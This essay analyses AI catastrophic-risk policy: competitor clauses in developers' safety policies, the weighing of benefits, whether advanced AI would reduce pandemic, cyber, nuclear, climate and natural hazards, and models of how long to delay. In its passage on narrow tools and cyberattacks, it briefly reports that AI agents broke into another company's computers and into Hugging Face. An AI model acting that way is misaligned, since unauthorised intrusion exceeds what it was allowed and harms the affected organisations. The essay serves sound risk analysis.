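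Defenders of competitor clauses argue that a careful company can't lower the total risk much by itself. That depends on how large the risks are and whether they have a common cause. The table shows the chance that at least one of five developers causes a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe from each developer | All five continue | One stops | All five stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, independent | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
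| 10%, independent | 41% | 34% | 0 |
| 10%, all sharing one flaw | 10% | 10% | 0 |

When the risks are small and independent, a company that stops removes almost exactly its own share of the risk, so the defence is weak. When the risks are larger, some of the catastrophes it would have caused would happen anyway because of other companies. If all five models share a flaw, so that either every developer causes the catastrophe or none does, one company stopping doesn't reduce the risk at all. But in every row, all five stopping would remove the whole risk.

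Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be right, since a company with no frontier model has less influence over rules for frontier models, and some safety research requires access to one. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so there is no record of how much safety would be lost. Anthropic also profits from continuing.

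The main objection is that companies using this defence treat their competitors' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company may well be unable to avoid those risks. But if five companies each treat the risks from the other four as unavoidable, all five continue because of risks that they could avoid together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, when companies also count models that they only expect from competitors, each one behaves recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

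Williams and colleagues add that a company would find it hard to establish the facts. To use its clause properly, it must measure a rival's capabilities, work out which safeguards the rival has, some of them secret, and judge how much risk its own change would add. Companies find it difficult to measure capabilities even in their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection in May 2025 while it was still determining whether the model needed it. If a company protects a model more than necessary, it loses some money and time. If it overestimates a rival's model and lowers its own safeguards as a result, the public bears the added risk, and competition gives the company a reason to make that mistake.

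They also point out that the argument would sound strange in other fields. An aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. The closest precedent they find is in biosecurity, where a laboratory that starts working with a virus may add little risk if many others already handle it, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

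The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the February rewrite more sharply in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that it has no gate a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead. Otherwise, he says, Anthropic plans to match competitors' strong safety measures unless it makes a considerable effort to do so and fails. Anthropic partly answers this in the July version by saying that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A promise to consider pausing is weaker than a commitment to pause, but an unconditional commitment would add little safety if a company expected to break it under pressure.

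The defence works best as a reason for governments to regulate every developer, and Anthropic also uses it that way. If all developers faced the same limit on absolute risk, careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. Until such a limit exists, a competitor clause is easiest to justify for the narrow kind of misuse where attackers demonstrably have an equally good alternative, and hardest to justify for accidents and loss of control.

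### Whether benefits count, and on what evidence

Some of the policies count a model's benefits in favour of releasing it. Anthropic must explain in its reports whether the benefits justify the identified risks, "and if so why". When it relies on marginal risk, it must also describe the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model openly outweigh the risks. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta considers benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. Tse and colleagues tell developers of open models to weigh added risk against added benefit, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

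None of these provisions sets a standard of evidence for the benefits. Anthropic's policy requires evaluations of its models' capabilities and behavior, but only an explanation of their benefits. Evidence of benefits is hard to get. The Penda Health trials, for example, found better clinical work but could not show that patients did better. Testing whether a company can influence policy by staying at the frontier is much harder than testing a diagnostic tool.

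Loose standards for benefits can also spread between companies. Williams and colleagues note that if Meta releases a model with weaker safeguards because it expects large benefits, other companies can cite that model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Those companies would be relying on Meta's estimate of its model's benefits without checking it.

A company that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefit. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year by improving medical care, but a rival's model would save 900 of those people anyway. If the company leaves out the harm that the rival would have caused, it has to leave out those 900 lives too and count only the other 100. Similarly, a developer that claims its new model would help prevent a pandemic or a war would have to show that the models already available could not do the same.

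## Which other catastrophes could advanced AI prevent?

Some people defend taking the risks of advanced AI by pointing to other dangers it might remove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If such a system did what people wanted, he writes, it could "help coordinate efforts to avoid war, counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers". Without it, he writes, humanity faces "some level of ongoing existential risk that looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies appear. He also discusses medical benefits, such as curing disease and ageing, but these are separate from preventing catastrophes.

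An article in Scientific American opposes a halt to AI development because people care about AI's benefits. It adds that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". That is true, but the existence of other dangers doesn't show that AI would reduce them, and it might leave them unchanged or make them worse.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The comparison applies to other catastrophic risks only if advanced AI would reduce them, as the operation would treat the disease. His claim is about a superintelligence that people have made safe, so it doesn't automatically apply to the next model a company wants to release.

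### How large are the other hazards?

The benefit of using AI against a hazard can't exceed the risk that the hazard poses. Two sets of estimates cover most of the hazards that people expect AI to reduce.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published one set of estimates in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. Aird (2020) lists them in a database alongside other people's. The second set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were about half subject experts and half superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's estimates.

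| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure ÷ XPT's | XPT: a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | none given | – | none given |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2 | 0.05% |
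| AI, for comparison | 10% | 0.38% | 26 | 2.13% |

The first two columns measure slightly different things. Ord counts existential catastrophes of every kind, including those that leave survivors. The XPT counted only extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000, and its period ends 20 years earlier. These differences should make Ord's figures higher, but they can hardly explain why his figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' while his figure for nuclear war is close to theirs.

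The disagreement also changes which hazard matters most. Engineered pandemics account for about 94 per cent of Ord's total for the non-AI hazards in the table. Nuclear war accounts for about 82 per cent of the superforecasters' total, and that total is less than 0.1 per cent. Adding medians is crude, but the contrast is too large to depend on it. AI's potential to prevent these catastrophes therefore depends mainly on how it affects biological risk under Ord's figures, or nuclear risk under the superforecasters'.

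Other estimates differ even more. In Aird's database, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. James Fodor, in a critique of Ord, gave 0.0002 per cent over a century, which is 10,000 times lower, and warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously. Ord says his own figures should be right only to an order of magnitude. Aird adds that many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's estimates, so agreement between estimates is weak confirmation.

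Months of debate didn't settle the matter either. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the forecasts of the tournament's participants barely converged. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that 10 of 161 forecasters had put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero, which is hard to defend.

The tournament also came close to testing the prevention claim directly. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, which they took to mean cheap AI able to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median was 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for AI experts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, without this assumption, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per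 cent for experts.

So neither group seems to have expected advanced AI to make extinction less likely overall. This is weak evidence, because fewer people answered the follow-up survey and the two expert groups differed. The question didn't name a cause of extinction, and many participants may have thought only of extinction caused by AI.

### Four tests for a prevention claim

Before counting a smaller hazard as a benefit of frontier models, an analyst should ask four questions:

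1. Has anyone shown the effect, or have people only projected it?
2. Does it need a frontier general-purpose model, or would a narrow tool do? A narrow tool is software built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.
3. Would the world lose the benefit if a developer withheld one release?
4. Does the same capability also increase the hazard?

A claim that fails the first test may still be true, since nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future system will prevent a war, but it deserves less weight than a measured effect. If a claim fails the second or third test, the benefit may be real, but it can't justify the model's risks because people could have it without that model.

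The second test matters most for catastrophic risk. A program that can only predict protein shapes won't break into another company's computers, the way OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Where narrow tools can provide the protection, society can get much of the benefit without the dangers of general capability. Narrow tools can still be dangerous in their own field, though, so the fourth test applies to them too.

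### Pandemics

AI could help detect outbreaks early and develop vaccines and treatments. Metagenomic sequencing, a promising detection method, reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and can reveal an unknown virus before doctors notice unusual illness. AI could search the results for a sequence that is spreading quickly and suggest which parts of the virus a vaccine should target.

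Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted about 200 million. This is a large scientific gain, but it came from a narrow tool built for that task, and it doesn't show that a pandemic has become less likely or less deadly.

Experts had expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two years, but several were ready within one, before today's general-purpose AI models existed. Once the vaccines were designed, researchers still had to run trials, companies had to make billions of doses, and governments had to persuade people to take them. A model that designs vaccines faster would shorten the design stage much more than the others.

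Several other defences need little AI of any kind. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light in offices and schools would work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen. These measures also have an advantage under the fourth test, because an air filter, for example, would not help someone start an epidemic.

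This isn't true of biological knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that early sceptics thought language models could tell attackers only what a search engine already could. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, replies that typing a question and getting a complete answer is starkly different from having to look for the pieces and probably failing. *Transformer* distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which work directly on proteins and other molecules. These tools pass the second test more easily than the fourth, because a program that helps design a useful protein might also help design a harmful one.

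The most detailed forecast of how AI could change the risk of a human-caused epidemic comes from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59 per cent had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The participants then revised their estimates, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

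| Scenario | Experts' median chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

A yearly chance of 0.3 per cent means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5 per cent means one about every 67 years. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about how this ability would affect the risk, the 1.5 per cent figure applied almost as soon as they gave it.

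The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people tricking models into giving dangerous help, a requirement that developers keep their most capable models closed, and a law requiring DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together they would cut the risk from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk but is still slightly above the baseline. Participants estimated the total chance of an epidemic, so anyone who expected AI to help defenders could have allowed for that. The median expert apparently didn't expect the help to outweigh the harm by 2028.

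A second estimate supports the same conclusion. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers an AI system that lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which would mean an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). A summary of the report gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, so the estimate evidently changed between versions. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

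Experts have to make these forecasts without a record of attacks to check them against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the number of sophisticated modern attacks with biological weapons at effectively zero. It recommends that panels include people who know biological weapons and people who run defences, as well as biosecurity researchers.

The laboratory trial with novices by Hong and colleagues provides a check on forecasters' judgement, because the Forecasting Research Institute had people predict the result before the trial finished. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median prediction that 12 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI as well. In the trial, 6.6 per cent succeeded with the internet alone and 5.2 per cent with AI as well. The forecasters had overestimated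 how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work. Forecasters in the earlier study had instead underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test.

Both errors affect the jump from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. The ability that AI reached sooner than expected may also matter less than expected. Even at the top of the trial's error range, the gain is 6 percentage points, less than the 10 in the lone-attacker scenario, although later models could help more. On this evidence, biological risk is more likely to rise than fall in the near term, but a fivefold rise is only a median guess.

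These forecasts also concern a much smaller disaster than Ord's, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Covid killed perhaps 250 times as many without threatening the survival of the species. AI could make these smaller epidemics more common and still reduce the risk of extinction if, for instance, it made the very worst ones easier to contain, though nobody has shown that it would.

### Would AI prevent biological risks that it had helped to create?

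*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* gives another argument against the prevention claim. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because biology isn't advanced enough. If AI packed a century of research into the next ten years, people might learn how in the 2030s instead of the 2120s. This could happen even if every model refused to discuss weapons, since general progress in biology would also help attackers. If an AI then stopped the pathogen, it would be protecting people from a danger that AI had brought forward.

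The obvious reply is that others would create the danger anyway. Even according to the essay, humanity will probably reach this level of knowledge within a hundred years without AI. On that view, AI changes when the dangerous period begins and how long it lasts. A shorter period could be safer, but only if its length fell by a larger factor than the yearly risk rose. If the yearly risk rose fivefold, the period would have to be less than a fifth as long.

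The essay's answer is that speed itself is dangerous. Laws, inspections and stockpiles take years to set up, even with very capable software. If scientists foresee a dangerous technique 20 years before an amateur can use it, governments have time to respond, but AI might cut those 20 years to two. This seems right about institutions, but it's less clear for defences that AI would also speed up.

A second reply is that faster biology should help defenders more than attackers, because far more people work on curing disease than on causing it. This balance determines how large the risk is, because an attack needs someone who wants to carry it out and defences that fail, as well as the ability to make a pathogen that spreads widely and kills almost everyone it infects. The essay therefore goes too far when it treats the balance as irrelevant on the grounds that this ability would go from zero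 to something above zero regardless. It's also uncertain whether such a pathogen is possible, since spreading widely and killing almost everyone infected may work against each other.

The essay's last argument is that an AI could remove the danger completely only by controlling all biological research, which would mean that humans had lost control of something important. But reducing the danger also counts as prevention. The experts in the 2025 study expected ordinary laws and company safeguards to undo most of the added risk, and those measures leave people in charge.

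Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether defences arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop. General models speed up both. A government that wanted the defences first could pay directly for sequencing, air filtration and DNA screening, and use narrow AI tools where they help. Doing so wouldn't stop AI companies from accelerating the rest of biology, but having that option weakens the case for accelerating AI to protect against pandemics.

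### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have no row in the earlier table because neither set of estimates includes them as a separate cause of extinction. They would more likely contribute to another disaster, for example by shutting down power and water supplies or interfering with weapons. One XPT team, quoted by Hadshar, imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, takes over industrial control systems and starts a nuclear war.

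Attackers get into computers through flaws in software, and a model that finds those flaws first lets programmers repair them. But attackers and defenders search for flaws in almost the same way, so cybersecurity is the clearest example of a capability that helps both attack and defense.

After a software flaw is found, defenders have to write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix. Defenders have some advantages, because they can examine their own code before releasing it and search for flaws openly. If they used a new model thoroughly before attackers had it, AI could make software safer on balance. If both got it at the same time, organisations that are slow to install updates would probably suffer first.

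The criminal who extorted 17 organisations and the agents that broke into Hugging Face have already shown that AI can contribute to cyberattacks. To demonstrate a matching benefit, defenders would have to show not only that a model found flaws, but also that people repaired them and that successful attacks then became less common or less damaging.

Researchers could measure how well AI protects against cyberattacks by comparing organisations that adopted AI defences early with similar ones that adopted them late, much as Anderson and Davis compared neighbourhoods with more and less use of Uber. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of breach reports, lists of known software flaws and severity scores for those flaws. These records cover ordinary crimes, not catastrophes, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence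 that AI could prevent a rare attack on a country's power grid.

Older automatic tools already find some kinds of software flaws, but a general model that can read unfamiliar code and reason about it may find others. The claim therefore does better on the second test here than for pandemics. It does worse on the third, because a developer that withholds a model from the public can still give access to the people who maintain important software. That would keep much of the protective benefit, although a small company without access would have to wait for others to repair the programs it uses.

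### Nuclear war

Ord and the superforecasters are closest on nuclear war, at 0.1 and 0.074 per cent, but other estimates differ widely. Aird's database also includes a median of 1 per cent for extinction by 2100, from the 2008 conference, and 0.005 per cent for an unrecoverable collapse or extinction within a century, from a 2015 report. Dave Denkenberger's model of full-scale nuclear war, based partly on a survey with seven respondents, puts the expected loss at about 0.29 per cent of humanity's long-run potential every year. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051 per cent.

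The superforecasters rated nuclear war the largest hazard for disasters short of extinction. They gave it a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. If AI could make nuclear war much less likely, this would be one of its most valuable effects.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might prevent war by advising leaders on the likely consequences of large decisions and by helping countries coordinate. More modest systems might help inspectors check whether a country was keeping to a treaty, or help officers recognise a false alarm. These are all projections. A war that doesn't happen leaves no record of what prevented it, and nuclear war between major powers has never happened, so even a system that worked well would struggle to pass the first test.

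AI could also make nuclear war more likely. One XPT team wrote that AI might make a nuclear first strike more or less feasible, or might not change deterrence much. Sensors that track submarines, for instance, could reassure a country about an enemy's movements or tempt it to destroy the enemy's weapons first. Another team worried that armed forces overestimate themselves and misunderstand the new technology they adopt, and thought this made an AI-related nuclear war more likely over time.

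It is also unclear whether a lack of good advice is the main problem. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads fell for decades after 1986 because governments negotiated and verified reductions, which they did without advanced AI. Relations between the United States and Russia are now so bad that a new treaty is hard to negotiate. A better adviser would help mainly when leaders wanted an agreement but couldn't find one, and each side would have reason to distrust a system built by the other.

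Withholding a single commercial release would probably do little harm here, because treaty inspection and early warning are specialised tasks for which governments could commission narrow systems. Bostrom's broader hope is that a machine could find a way out of a conflict that no diplomat had seen. This is the only use that clearly requires general intelligence, and it has the least evidence behind it.

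### Climate change

Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at 0.1 per cent over the century. A 2015 estimate in Aird's database is ten times lower. Ord thinks the indirect effect may be larger, because climate change strains relations between countries and takes up effort that could go towards other problems. He guesses that if climate change stopped being an issue, total existential risk over the next hundred years would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

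Some of the worst outcomes have become less likely since he wrote. Emissions are not following the most extreme of the standard scenarios, and scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range makes very good outcomes less likely as well as very bad ones. Frontier models contributed little to either change, which shows that the hazard AI would reduce can also shrink for other reasons.

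AI could help cut emissions by balancing electricity grids, reducing waste in factories and buildings, and finding better materials for batteries. But the data centres that train and run AI models use electricity, much of which comes from fossil fuels worldwide. The net effect is the emissions from these data centres minus the emissions that AI helps avoid.

Avoided emissions are harder to establish than a data centre's electricity use, which a meter records. They depend on what a factory or a grid operator would have done otherwise, much as the benefit of a Waymo trip depends on how the passenger would have travelled. In an invented example, data centres emit 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and companies using AI emit 100 million tonnes less than before.

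Net change = 60 − 100 = −40 million tonnes

If the companies could have made half of those savings with ordinary control software, AI deserves credit for only 50 million tonnes.

Net change = 60 − 50 = +10 million tonnes

The calculation should also separate kinds of AI. A small model that forecasts wind power for a grid may use very little electricity, while a frontier chatbot may use a lot and save no emissions. Crediting frontier models with the small model's savings makes them look better than they are. Cheaper energy can also lead people to use more of it, just as American fuel-economy rules led people to drive more.

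A frontier model might still find something that narrow software would miss, such as a much cheaper way to store electricity. That possibility deserves some weight, but somebody would then have to build the equipment, and factories, power lines and planning permission would often limit how quickly they could do it. Withholding one release would delay such a discovery only if no other model could make it.

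### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The claim that AI could prevent catastrophes is simplest for natural disasters, because AI doesn't cause them. They also pose the smallest risk of the hazards considered. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* likewise reports that a supervolcano is about 100 times as likely to threaten civilisation as asteroids and comets combined. The 2015 report in Aird's database instead gives asteroids the higher risk, at 0.00013 per cent, compared with 0.00003 per cent for supervolcanoes.

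Astronomers have already found and tracked almost all the large asteroids in the solar system, using telescopes and ordinary software. AI could speed up the search for the rest, but the remaining risk is tiny. A method for deflecting asteroids would also raise a problem under the fourth test, because somebody could use it to push one towards the Earth. Since the natural risk is about 1 in a million, even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection.

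Nobody can currently stop a supervolcano from erupting. The main threat would be hunger, since the dust could block sunlight and ruin harvests, and the world holds only about six months of food. AI might improve warnings or help researchers develop foods that need little sunlight. Larger food reserves would also help, both after an eruption and after a nuclear war. Even if AI removed every natural disaster in this category, Ord's figures imply that existential risk would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point over a century.

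### The hazards compared

The sizes below are Ord's estimates of existential risk to 2120, followed by the XPT superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100.

| Hazard | Size | Direction of AI's effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3%; 0.01% | Probably up in the near term, possibly down later | Expert forecasts for the rise, projection for the later fall |
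| Natural pandemics | 0.01%; 0.0018% | Probably down | Narrow tools have sped up research, but a lower risk is a projection |
| Cyberattack | No separate estimate | Both up and down | Documented attacks, while the net effect is uncertain |
| Nuclear war | 0.1%; 0.074% | Unclear | Arguments on both sides, with no measured effect |
| Climate change | 0.1%; none given | Unclear, and different for narrow and frontier models | Data centres' electricity use is measurable, but avoided emissions depend on assumptions |
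| Supervolcanoes | 0.01%; part of 0.0043% for all natural disasters | Slightly down | Projection |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001%; part of the same 0.0043% | Slightly down, unless somebody misuses deflection | Tracking works without frontier models, and any further gain is a projection |

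## Would delaying advanced AI raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Delaying advanced AI lowers the total risk of catastrophe if each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers pose during that year. On Toby Ord's estimates of those dangers, even slow progress in AI safety would justify a delay of decades. But that result depends on safety research continuing, nobody evading the delay, and the other dangers not growing during it.

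### Risks that build up and risks taken once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from doing something once, such as switching on the first superintelligence. This risk doesn't build up with each year of waiting, and a delay may give people time to make the step safer.

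In the calculations below, the background hazard is the yearly probability of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. The transition risk is the one-time probability that the arrival of advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

If the background hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. On these assumptions, an AI that ended the hazard would eventually be worth building even at a high transition risk, because never building it would make catastrophe almost certain.

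The hazard might not stay constant, though. Suppose treaties, air filters and other measures eliminated it after a century. The total background risk would then be about 10 per cent, and building AI today would be safer than never building it only if the transition risk were lower than that.

### How long to wait in the simplest model

Suppose that advanced AI either causes a catastrophe when it arrives or ends all other catastrophic risk. If the world waits T years before launching it, the chance of coming through safely is:

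**Survival = e^(−λT) × (1 − p(T))**

Here λ is the background hazard and p(T) is the transition risk after T years. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well.

Suppose also that safety research removes a fixed proportion k of the remaining transition risk each year. Another year of delay then lowers the transition risk by kp. It costs λ(1 − p), which is the background hazard counted only in the cases where AI would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain and the cost are equal:

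kp = λ(1 − p), which gives **p = λ/(k + λ)**

With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, this threshold is 0.001 ÷ 0.051, or about 2 per cent. A transition risk that starts at 10 per cent takes about 33 years to fall that far. With a background hazard of 1 per cent, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The starting risk of 10 per cent is already below that, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

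| Years of delay | Survival with a background hazard of 0.1% | Survival with a background hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| 33 | 94.9% | 70.5% |
| 60 | 93.7% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 90.4% | 36.8% |

In the middle column, the first ten years of delay bring most of the benefit, and a delay of a century is barely better than none. The last column shows how much a mistake about the background hazard could reduce the chance of survival. If the hazard is really 1 per cent, a 33-year delay reduces that chance by almost 20 percentage points, whereas launching at once when the hazard is 0.1 per cent reduces it by about 5.

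The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent and a starting risk of 10 per cent, it changes as follows:

| Transition risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | none |
| 1% | 10 years |
| 3% | 38 years |
| 10% | 23 years |
| 50% | 8 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is fast enough to solve most of the problem soon. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his 2026 model, although he judges outcomes by years of life for people alive now instead of by whether civilisation survives.

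AI might remove only a fraction r of the background hazard. People face the rest whether they launch early or late, so rλ replaces λ in the formula. A background hazard of 1 per cent, of which AI would remove a tenth, therefore implies the same 33-year wait as a hazard of 0.1 per cent that AI would remove entirely. If AI would make the other hazards worse, r is negative and launching is never optimal in the model.

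### Earlier versions of the calculation

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published an early version in the post *Differential Technological Development*. The post used the survey from the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this and other risks for the remaining 14. The post spread those 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would make these other risks negligible.

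On these numbers, if AI arrived a year sooner, people would avoid about 0.16 percentage points of other risk. Hurrying would cancel out that benefit if it raised AI risk from 5 to 5.16 per cent. Under the post's assumption that 20 more years of research would halve AI risk, each year of research would reduce it by an average of 0.125 points, so speeding up would be slightly safer on average.

The result is close, and it changes with the assumed pace of research. If research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year, halving it in 20 years means removing about 3.5 per cent a year. The first year's gain is then 0.17 points instead of 0.125, and a delay of about three years becomes worthwhile. Open Philanthropy called the net effect unclear and had little confidence in the survey. It also noted that the other risks may not be spread evenly over time. If AI were due in 2050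 and a dangerous manufacturing technology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from that technology.

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives more support to delay. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. By Ord's estimates, state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add about 0.003 points a year, roughly 300 times less than the research would remove.

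The best argument for speed in McAleese's analysis is that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies if it arrived before them. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions might also be step risks, with a combined probability of about 8 per cent this century. Spread over a century, however, that is about 0.09 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the yearly reduction in risk that McAleese expects from safety research. McAleese concludes that an extra year's delay might still reduce the total risk, but that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise.

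This conclusion depends heavily on the guess that the risk would fall by 1 point a year. McAleese expected a growing number of researchers to make up for the problems getting harder, so that the risk would fall by the same amount each year and reach zero after 50 years. If research instead removed 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall just as fast at first but would still be 18 per cent after 50 years. With a background hazard of 0.09 per cent, the best delay would then be about 120 years.

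The formula in the previous section follows Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist. Binder assumes that people can launch a superintelligence whenever they choose and that an unsafe one kills everybody. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent.

Binder's model also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that fears losing a war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its own risk of destruction at 1 per cent a year, and the transition risk falls by 5 per cent a year, it will launch when the transition risk reaches 17 per cent. Humanity, facing a hazard of only 0.1 per cent a year, would do better to wait until the transition risk was 2 per cent.

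### What if the estimates are wrong by a factor of 30?

The table applies the same formula to three of the competing sets of estimates, assuming that research removes 5 per cent of the transition risk each year. The first two rows use the totals for the non-AI hazards compared earlier.

| Estimates | Background hazard per year | Starting AI risk | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
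| Ord | 0.036% | 10% | 0.7% | 53 years |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.38% | 0.02% | 56 years |
| 2008 conference | 0.16% | 5% | 3.2% | 9 years |

Ord's estimates in both columns are about 30 times the superforecasters', but the best delays are almost the same because they depend mainly on the ratio of AI risk to background hazard. People who think both risks are proportionally higher can therefore agree with less worried people about timing. They would disagree about the benefit of waiting, which adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of survival using Ord's estimates but only 0.3 using the superforecasters'.

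Mixing the two sets of estimates changes the answer. Someone who accepts Ord's background hazard and the superforecasters' AI risk should launch immediately, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' background hazard and Ord's AI risk should wait about 120 years.

These delays are illustrations. The AI figures are forecasts covering most of a century and already allow for some safety work, so the risk from launching today could be much higher. Including Ord's separate allowance for unforeseen dangers would shorten the delay based on his figures to about 34 years.

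### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Some economists make a different argument for speed, which applies to technology as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a yearly hazard that depends only on the technologies that exist at the time. The risk at each level of technology is the yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there, so advancing faster reduces the risk at every dangerous level.

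If technology stopped advancing, the yearly hazard would stay at its present level forever, so catastrophe would eventually become certain. If a shock returned the world to the technology of 1924, the yearly hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

This argument works for state risks. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (January 2025) also consider risks that come from developing something new, such as running a virology experiment or building an AI with unknown effects. In their formula, the hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power. In the invented example below, society has to get through a dangerous period that, at normal speed, lasts 50 years and has a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year.

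| Speed | What the hazard depends on | Yearly hazard | Years | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0.2% | 50 | 90.5% |
| Double | Existing technology only | 0.2% | 25 | 95.1% |
| Double | Speed of development | 0.4% | 25 | 90.5% |
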